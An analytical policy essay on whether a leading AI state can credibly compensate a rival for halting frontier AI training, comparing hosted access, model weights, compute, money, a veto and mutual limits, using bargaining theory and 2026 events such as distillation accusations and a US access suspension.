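Hosted access to a general model could help almost every office and laboratory in B. A can adjust nearly everything about the service, including which generation of model B gets, how fast it runs, how many copies can run at once, which requests it refuses and how closely A monitors its use. But most adjustments that make the service safer for A make it less useful to B. A slow model cannot do a country's office work, and a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block a vaccine researcher.

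Monitoring would be especially hard for B to accept. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company keeps data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and that this policy has drawbacks for its relations with customers. Under a similar rule, A would always hold the last month of the B health ministry's work with A's models.

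A general model also has military uses that are hard to separate from civilian ones. According to Techzine, Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and the organisations allowed to use it may do so only for defence. But finding a flaw to repair it is mostly the same work as finding it to attack. A would struggle to enforce a defence-only rule on B's armed forces.

Narrow models, such as those that read medical scans or schedule a factory's deliveries, avoid much of this trouble. Clare and colleagues think narrow applications raise fewer security concerns than general systems and recommend starting with them. A could even hand over the weights of a scan-reading model, since B could do little with it except read scans. Biology is an exception, because some skills that help design medicines also help design pathogens. The bigger problem is that narrow models are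 worth much less. B expected AI that could take on almost any job, and it could probably train many narrow models itself without going over A's limit.

### Weights and chips

If A gave B the weights of a general model, B's engineers could remove the safeguards and continue training it, which would give B an excellent start on a new frontier program. Clare and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that technology that brings a lagging state closer to the leader may encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

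Computing power is easier to control if B rents it in A's data centres, where A can increase, reduce or end the supply. A would want B to use it only to run models. Clare and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' work to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. Chips installed in B would need controls built into the hardware, and Clare and colleagues say these controls still require a lot of research.

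Even perfect controls would leave a gap, because running a model can help to train one. Developers use strong models' answers as training data. They also train models by trial and error, where much of the computing goes into running the model and scoring its attempts. A model can also often solve harder problems if it has more computing power for each one, so B could get more out of an old model by running it for longer, and it might use some of those longer runs for its army.

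### Drugs, money and votes

A could keep its models at home and share what they produce. If A's AI designed a cancer drug and A gave B the formula with a permanent right to make it, B would have something valuable that A could not take back, while learning almost nothing about how to build AI. This option combines safety and permanence better than any other on the list. But A would choose which diseases to work on unless B had a say, and a supply of new drugs would not replace the growth B had expected across its whole economy.

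Money is more flexible, since B could spend it on whatever it needed most, but B could also spend it on chips, engineers or missiles. B's main doubt would be whether the payments would continue. Clare and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' target for foreign aid in 2023. They also describe how OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. As its value grew, OpenAI planned to drop the cap to attract investors, and in 2025 it did. A fund held abroad would not remove the doubt, because A might be able to freeze it, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

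A could also give B a say in decisions, from a seat on a committee that tests A's models to a veto over how A uses them. A veto would address B's fear of what A might do with its lead, which no amount of services can do. It would also change the military balance, even though B would receive no weapons. A could make a smaller concession by giving B a vote on any decision to suspend B's access. A would still control the computers and could ignore the vote, but only by openly breaking the agreement.

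The ratings in this table are rough judgements about a B that has good engineers and has stopped its largest training runs.

| Benefit | Worth to B | How easily A can withdraw it | Help in rebuilding B's program | Added military power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted general model | High if it is much better than B's own | Within minutes | Some, by training on its answers | Some, even with filters |
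| Narrow models | High in a few fields | Easily if hosted, hardly at all if handed over | Little | Little, except in biology |
| Weights of a general model | High, but falling as the model ages | Practically impossible | A great deal | High |
| Computing power for running models | High | Easily if rented, slowly if the chips are in B | Some, and more if the controls fail | Considerable |
| Drugs and other finished products | Moderate | A can stop new ones but cannot recall old ones | Almost none | Little |
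| Money or a share of profits | Depends on the amount | A can stop future payments and perhaps freeze funds | Indirect, through purchases | Indirect, through purchases |
| A say in decisions | High if it includes a veto | A can ignore it, but only openly | Little | High if it covers A's military AI |

### Why the safest offers reassure B least

Most of what A could give without much risk is either easy to withdraw or of little strategic use. The weights and the veto would reassure B most, but both are forms of power-sharing because they would shift the balance of power between the two states. A very large sum of money that A could never recover would also be a form of power-sharing, because it would make B stronger.

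Distrust makes this worse, as a made-up example shows. Suppose hosted access to A's newest models is worth 10 a year to B, and A promises it for ten years. If B fully trusted A, the promise would be worth 100. If B thinks there is a 20 percent chance each year, starting with the first, that A will end the service permanently, the promise is worth only about 36. A single set of weights, worth 10 in the first year and 30 percent less each year after that, would be worth about 32 over the same period. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 30 percent, the value of hosted access falls to about 23, and B should prefer the weights.

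The less B trusts A, the more it will want benefits that A cannot take back. But A has the least reason to give these to a state it distrusts. Drug formulas and narrow models partly avoid this conflict because they can be both permanent and fairly harmless, so A could sensibly hand them over at the start. Doing so would show some goodwill, but these benefits are too small to compensate B for losing a frontier program.

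### How hosted access can help a rival train its own models

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The method is common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The copy does not contain the original's weights and usually performs worse, but its developer saves much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers.

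In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models gained from them.

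Distillation matters to A because A's demand limits the computing power that B uses for training. If B trained on the answers of A's best model, it could build a more capable model with the same computing power. The guarantee would then weaken the limit it was meant to compensate B for. A could look for suspicious patterns of questions, but a country that used A's models in all its schools and hospitals would send billions of ordinary questions, and a few million meant for distillation would be hard to find among them.

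Refusing access would not fully prevent distillation either. According to Clare and colleagues, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude were already officially unavailable in China in January 2025. If Anthropic's account is right, the developers got the answers anyway. A should therefore count only the additional distillation that a guarantee would allow, which may be much less than the total.

### What a halt would do to a three-month gap

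The value of A's models to B depends on what B could use without them. If B is China, it has good alternatives in *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

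Other estimates are mostly a little larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about the same delay for tasks of 8 to 12 hours and says both kinds of model can do shorter ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. The secret tests may be the better guide, since developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

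A guarantee of American public models would therefore move China ahead by three to ten months, which would make little difference to most hospitals and shops. When Kimi came out in October, it also cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored just behind it on one widely used index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Slightly older American models would be worth even less, because on Raschka's measure Kimi already equals Claude Fable 5.1, which was one version behind Anthropic's best public model in December.

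This would change if China stopped training frontier models. Raschka found that Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared over the next 29 days, and the gap grew by the same amount. If B's best model stopped improving while A's continued to improve, a gap of 3 months would become 15 months after one year and 63 months after five. B could still make progress below the training limit. If better methods let it advance at half A's pace, the gap would be 9 months after one year and 33 months after five.

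The guarantee's value would therefore grow from very little at signing to a great deal five years later, but nearly all of that later value would only replace the models B would otherwise have built. B would gain about three months of progress compared with carrying on as before, in return for depending on A. A cut-off in the fifth year could immediately put B years behind where it would otherwise have been.

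Open-weight models from other countries would give B some protection. But if B were China, a halt would stop the supply of the best ones, which are Chinese. The next best come from American companies, which A's government could order to stop publishing them. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

A could offer to give B the weights of each of its models a year after release. A cut-off after five years would then leave B about 12 months behind, rather than 33 or 63. This would be one of the most useful promises A could make, and B could check every year whether A had kept it. But if B broke the agreement, it could restart its own program from only 12 months behind. Whether A could accept this depends on how much safety it thinks a one-year lead provides.

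### Public models and restricted ones

These comparisons cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A country without access to those models can miss discoveries made with them, as an announcement two days later showed. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they are keeping their methods secret.

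The companies had a good reason for this, since publishing the details would have helped attackers. The companies say that finding such weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that these ones do not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer American cryptography standards. Still, one government knew about the weaknesses before the rest of the world did. Even if B had been using every public model these companies sold, under a guarantee that A kept perfectly, B would have learned of the weaknesses only when the companies chose to announce them.

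Some foreign organisations obtained restricted models in 2026, but few of them were governments. In April Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it expanded in early June. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, names 15 countries with new partners, including Britain, Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, but not China. Most of the partners were companies or non-profits whose software or services many people rely on. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also reportedly got access. Feedbagel's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos AI access to Australia and 14 other countries* also lists the Australian government, though it only summarises other outlets. Britain's AI Security Institute had a different kind of access, since it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

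On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone to comply, though its other models stayed available. It believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and called the order a misunderstanding.

*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA lost its access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version. Two weeks later, the US government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI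 models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The interruption shows that a government can end hosted access within hours, even for its allies, over a worry that has nothing to do with them. It lasted less than three weeks, and nobody was trying to punish Europe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had spoken of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant only that the model was secure, but B's government would probably wonder whose interests its hospitals' AI would serve.

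ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), after five months of negotiations (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If A's guarantee covered only public models, B would miss the discoveries that matter most for its security. If it also covered restricted models, A would have to explain to its allies why a rival it had threatened to attack was getting immediate access to models they had waited months for.

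## Could the promise bind a coercer that has pulled far ahead?

State A could sincerely intend to keep its guarantee and still break it ten years later. By then, A's models would have kept improving while State B did no large training runs, so A would have much less to fear from B than when it signed. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

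### Why tomorrow's strength weakens today's promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that know war is costly sometimes fail to find a bargain that would avoid it. One of his answers is that nothing stops a state whose power is growing from demanding better terms once it is stronger. A declining rival may therefore prefer to fight early, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

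This argument doesn't require anyone to be greedy or dishonest. Before the First World War, German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder, and Austria could not have resisted. Fearon thinks Russia would have done so whatever its original intentions, so the promise would not have been worth proposing.

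A deal is even harder to reach when the thing one side gives up is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. This led to a war that, according to Fearon, both sides clearly wished to avoid. B's AI program is like those islands, since giving it up would widen A's lead.

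Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a rising state can credibly promise. Once it is strong, it will never settle for less than it could get by force, so it can promise only the remainder. Suppose AI brings A and B combined gains of 100 a year. In a conflict today, A could secure 60 a year and B 30, and the fighting would destroy the other 10. From next year, A could secure 85 by force and leave B with 5. B can then count on at most 15 a year from any agreement, because A would not accept less than 85.

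A could try to make up for this by giving B the whole 100 in the first year. If B values a gain 5 percent less for each year it has to wait, the deal is worth 385 to B, while a conflict now is worth 600. If A were not about to grow stronger, it could credibly leave B 40 in each later year, and the deal would be worth 860.

Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and the shift is large compared with what fighting would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, his formula implies that a patient B should fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy at least half, no shift is big enough to justify fighting. A war between nuclear powers would probably destroy more than half, so B might not attack A over a doubtful promise. But B could still turn the offer down and keep training. *Will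 competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the approach of superintelligence and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

As one way out, Fearon suggests that the rising state give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. For A, this would mean sharing power, for example by handing over model weights. Supplying hosted services would not be enough.

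### How far ahead is too far?

In the extreme case, A's AI gives it new weapons, protection against nuclear retaliation and so much wealth that it needs no trading partners. A could then break any agreement without consequences. B might foresee this and refuse a deal it would otherwise accept.

Patell and Guest explain that the usual penalties for breaking a promise would weaken, because governments normally impose them in later dealings, which a dominant state has little need of. In their formal model, a penalty restrains an aggressive state only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Gestures of goodwill that require large sacrifices don't help much either, because an aggressive state would willingly make them while it waited to become strong. A's intentions could also change as its leaders changed, or as power became available to them.

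Even if A delivered the promised benefits promptly for the first five years, B would have only weak evidence that A would deliver in the sixth. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that rising states tend to cooperate while others can still hurt them, whatever they mean to do later. In the early 2000s, the United States had difficulty inferring China's intentions from its cooperation, which was consistent with both friendly and hostile plans.

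Mazarr expects gradual, uneven progress, which is more encouraging for B. He thinks fields such as biology are too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master quickly, and that many advantages will take years to have practical effects, because people must validate discoveries and factories must make the goods. A would then still need other countries' minerals, customers and goodwill, and B could answer a missed delivery with an export ban. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality, so a government that expected a sudden leap might still act on its fear.

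The evidence so far fits Mazarr's view better than the extreme one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, which is hardly decisive. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show how suddenly an advantage can appear, but they were in a single field. However, Mazarr describes two countries that both keep developing AI. If B stopped, the gap would grow every month even if progress were smooth. His argument is therefore a better reason for B to keep training than to trust A after halting.

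A may also find this guarantee easier to keep than the promise of survival that Patell and Guest discuss. An aggressive A might gain enormously from dominating B, but ending B's AI services would save A only what they cost, and that cost would matter less as A grew richer. A benefit that took 1 percent of A's income today would take 0.1 percent if A's income grew tenfold, and even a modest penalty might then be enough to keep A paying.

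This works only for benefits that don't change the balance of power. As A's lead grew, it would give up more by sharing its newest weights or a veto over its military AI. A payment that A hardly noticed would also leave B falling further behind each year, which is part of what B feared.

B could accept without being certain that the promise would hold. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or may expect any advantage to be temporary. The promise then has to hold only until the situation changes.

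### What a doubtful stream of payments is worth

Another made-up example shows how much B should discount a long promise. Suppose a benefit is worth 10 a year to B, the first payment arrives at signing, and B again counts each year at 95 percent of the one before. If B trusted A completely, the stream would be worth 200. If each payment follows the last with probability 0.9, it is worth

10 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 69.

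If the probability is 0.6, the stream is worth about 23, so B should prefer a single payment of 30 now. The single payment is better whenever the probability is below about 0.7.

A growing lead would make the probability fall over time. Suppose it is 0.9 for the next three payments and 0.5 for every one after that. The stream is then worth about 38, of which 32 comes from the first four payments. Adding decades to such a guarantee would not make it much more attractive. A would do better to deliver more while B still has some leverage over it.

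### Paying early and dismantling late

Payment in advance needs no enforcer, because B already has the benefit. It works best for things that A cannot take back, such as drug formulas or money in B's own banks. The risk moves to A, because B could take the payment and resume training. A would have to rely on its threat to prevent that. A's legislature might also refuse to pay a rival a sum large enough to replace a national AI program. Even if it agreed, an amount that looks enormous today may look trivial in an economy that powerful AI has transformed, as Patell and Guest warn.

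The two states could limit what either might lose at once by exchanging concessions step by step, as Pauly recommends. B might close one data centre, receive a year's computing power and then close the next. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small transfer changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight, but one keeps making demands just small enough for the other to accept. B could likewise avoid war and still lose its program piece by piece.

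Bargaining can also fail when a single concession would abruptly shift the balance of power, as giving up a mountain pass might. For B, that concession could be closing its last cluster able to train a frontier model. B should keep that cluster open until A has delivered all the benefits that A cannot take back.

B could also halt its program without dismantling it, keeping the chips in storage and the engineers on other work. It could punish a broken promise by restarting on its own. Iran had a similar option under the 2015 deal, which let it keep enriching uranium on a small scale, and it expanded its enrichment after the United States withdrew. But the threat to restart would weaken as B's chips aged, its engineers lost practice and A's models improved. After five years B would be restarting from far behind, and A could strike the chips first because it would know from inspections where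 they were. A halted program would therefore protect B best in the first year or two, when A has the least reason to cheat.

### Putting assets beyond A's reach

A could place money or other assets with a neutral third party and lose them if it broke the agreement. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with this kind of escrow. If A gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and cheat the next day. It is hard to choose an amount large enough to deter a very rich state that its politicians would still agree to hand over. And a state with overwhelming power might take the assets back by force.

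Their most practical suggestion is for A, the leading state, to keep a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. A could use the chips remotely for as long as it kept its promise, so no date would need to be set for their return. If A broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A would therefore always have something to lose, but enforcing the promise would be hard for the host. A small country might not dare to act against A, while a large one would have interests of its own. The host would also have to act before A could retrieve the chips or replace them with better ones at home.

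A neutral party holding A's model weights could give B a usable model after a cut-off, without anyone having to punish A. But the neutral party would need each new version soon after release, and a dominant A could stop supplying updates some months before openly breaking the agreement.

A could run its models in sealed data centres on B's territory. If A then abandoned the agreement, B could seize the buildings and chips, and would be more willing to do so than any neutral country. But A could still lock the software remotely or withhold new models, leaving B with machines that might not work without A's permission. A would also worry that B's engineers would open the machines and copy the weights. Better locks would ease that worry but make the seized equipment less useful to B.

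A multinational supplier would make it harder for one government to cut B off. Urenco, which operates under a treaty between three governments, is a partial model. The owners would have to include countries willing to defy A, and the company would need its own data centres, engineers and weights outside A's territory. If it only resold A's models, A could order the original developer to end the supply. The IAEA's uranium fuel bank avoids this weakness because it holds the fuel itself, but stored AI models go out of date much faster than stored uranium.

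### Would a treaty bind the next government, or the companies?

If A were the United States, a ratified treaty would be harder to abandon than a president's promise. The Senate would have approved it by a two-thirds vote, so a later president who left it would be rejecting that approval as well as a predecessor's policy. But treaties usually allow withdrawal. The United States ratified the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and President George W. Bush left it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A treaty also cannot force later legislatures to fund what it promises. Powell lists Congress's inability to bind later Congresses among the reasons political bargains fail.

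Voters may not punish a leader for breaking such a promise. According to Yoder, experiments have found that the public punishes leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or doesn't punish them at all. Many voters care more about their country looking firm than about whether it keeps a concession to a rival. A leader who stopped free AI services for B might even gain popularity.

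International courts could do little against a great power. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The US government rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

Automatic penalties could avoid the veto. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" rule in the 2015 Iran deal, under which United Nations sanctions on Iran returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the rule had no matching penalty for the United States, so it could not protect Iran when the United States withdrew. To bind A, an automatic penalty would have to fall on A, perhaps by shutting down some of its data centres, and A would want to be very sure that an ordinary service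 failure could not trigger it.

If A were the United States, private companies would own the models that its government had promised. The government would have to buy the service from them or require them by law to provide it. Otherwise a company could raise its prices, retire a model or go bankrupt without anybody breaking the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how hard it is to tell whether a company that breaks international rules has its government's backing. B would have the same difficulty if a company's service became slower or worse. The paper suggests requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they are likely to notice them before an international inspector does.

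Voluntary pledges by the companies would be a poor substitute for a law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept their promises to the American government. They averaged 53 percent on sharing information and 23 percent on securing model weights. A pledge to supply a foreign rival would probably matter less to them than promises to their own government.

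### A share of the winnings

A share of profits would grow with A's lead, whereas a fixed payment would become smaller relative to that lead. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar commitment for companies. A shorter 2019 paper of the same name defines the clause as a commitment by AI companies to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could not earn without AI breakthroughs that transform the economy. The companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, when the promise still seemed cheap.

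*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a formal model to test whether competitors would want to sign a pledge to give away much of the prize if they win. Companies in the model race to build transformative AI, and each can go faster by cutting safety. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everyone's gains. If two companies are close, the leader cuts safety sharply to stay in front. The pledge makes losing less painful, so both can be more careful.

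An example using the model's formulas shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose each company thinks a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster, and giving the prize to good causes is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A leader ahead by 0.1 on the model's scale chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and expects a payoff of 0.2 out of a possible 1. If all the companies pledge 87 percent of the prize, that leader chooses full safety and its expected payoff rises to 0.65. But a leader ahead by 0.5 or more already chooses full safety and expects a payoff of 1, so the same pledge would only cut its payoff to 0.65.

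State A would likewise gain the most from sharing while B is close behind, and the least after B has stopped. This favours an early agreement, and Bova and colleagues find that companies that sign early rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead. However, this finding applies to the period before anyone has won. They acknowledge that a company with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A's own courts would have to enforce the pledge, and A's government could forbid payments to B or let the companies move their profits out of reach. In the model, the money also goes to good causes, and A would probably be less willing to enrich a rival.

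### Limits on A itself

Most of these devices are meant to restrain A after it has pulled far ahead. A limit on A's own training would stop it from pulling that far ahead. B could then give up its largest training runs without falling further behind, and would keep some ability to punish A by restarting them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes this approach. The United States and China would both stop advancing towards superintelligence, sit on the council governing the agreement, and enforce the deal against each other. Each could also try to verify the other's compliance itself, so neither would have to rely entirely on an international inspector.

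Such an agreement would still be fragile if either side could gain much by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers building enforceable rules into AI chips, uses a simple model of two rival blocs. It suggests choosing the agreement under which defecting first would least improve a side's chance of winning the race. A seven-month lead at signing would be a problem, because A would still have that lead if the race resumed. Detecting cheating quickly would help, as would letting B catch up before both stopped.

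A might also keep the agreement because it fears the race itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and allows that winning may do a state more harm than good. It calculates how great the harm must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. If A's leaders believed they might lose control of a superintelligent system, they would have a reason to keep to the limit even if B could not punish them.

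If A accepted such a limit, it would give up its chance to pull far ahead and much of the growth that was supposed to fund B's benefits. A coercer that feared only a dangerous project should find this easier to accept than one that wanted lasting superiority, so B could learn more about A's motives by asking for a matching limit than by asking for a larger payment.
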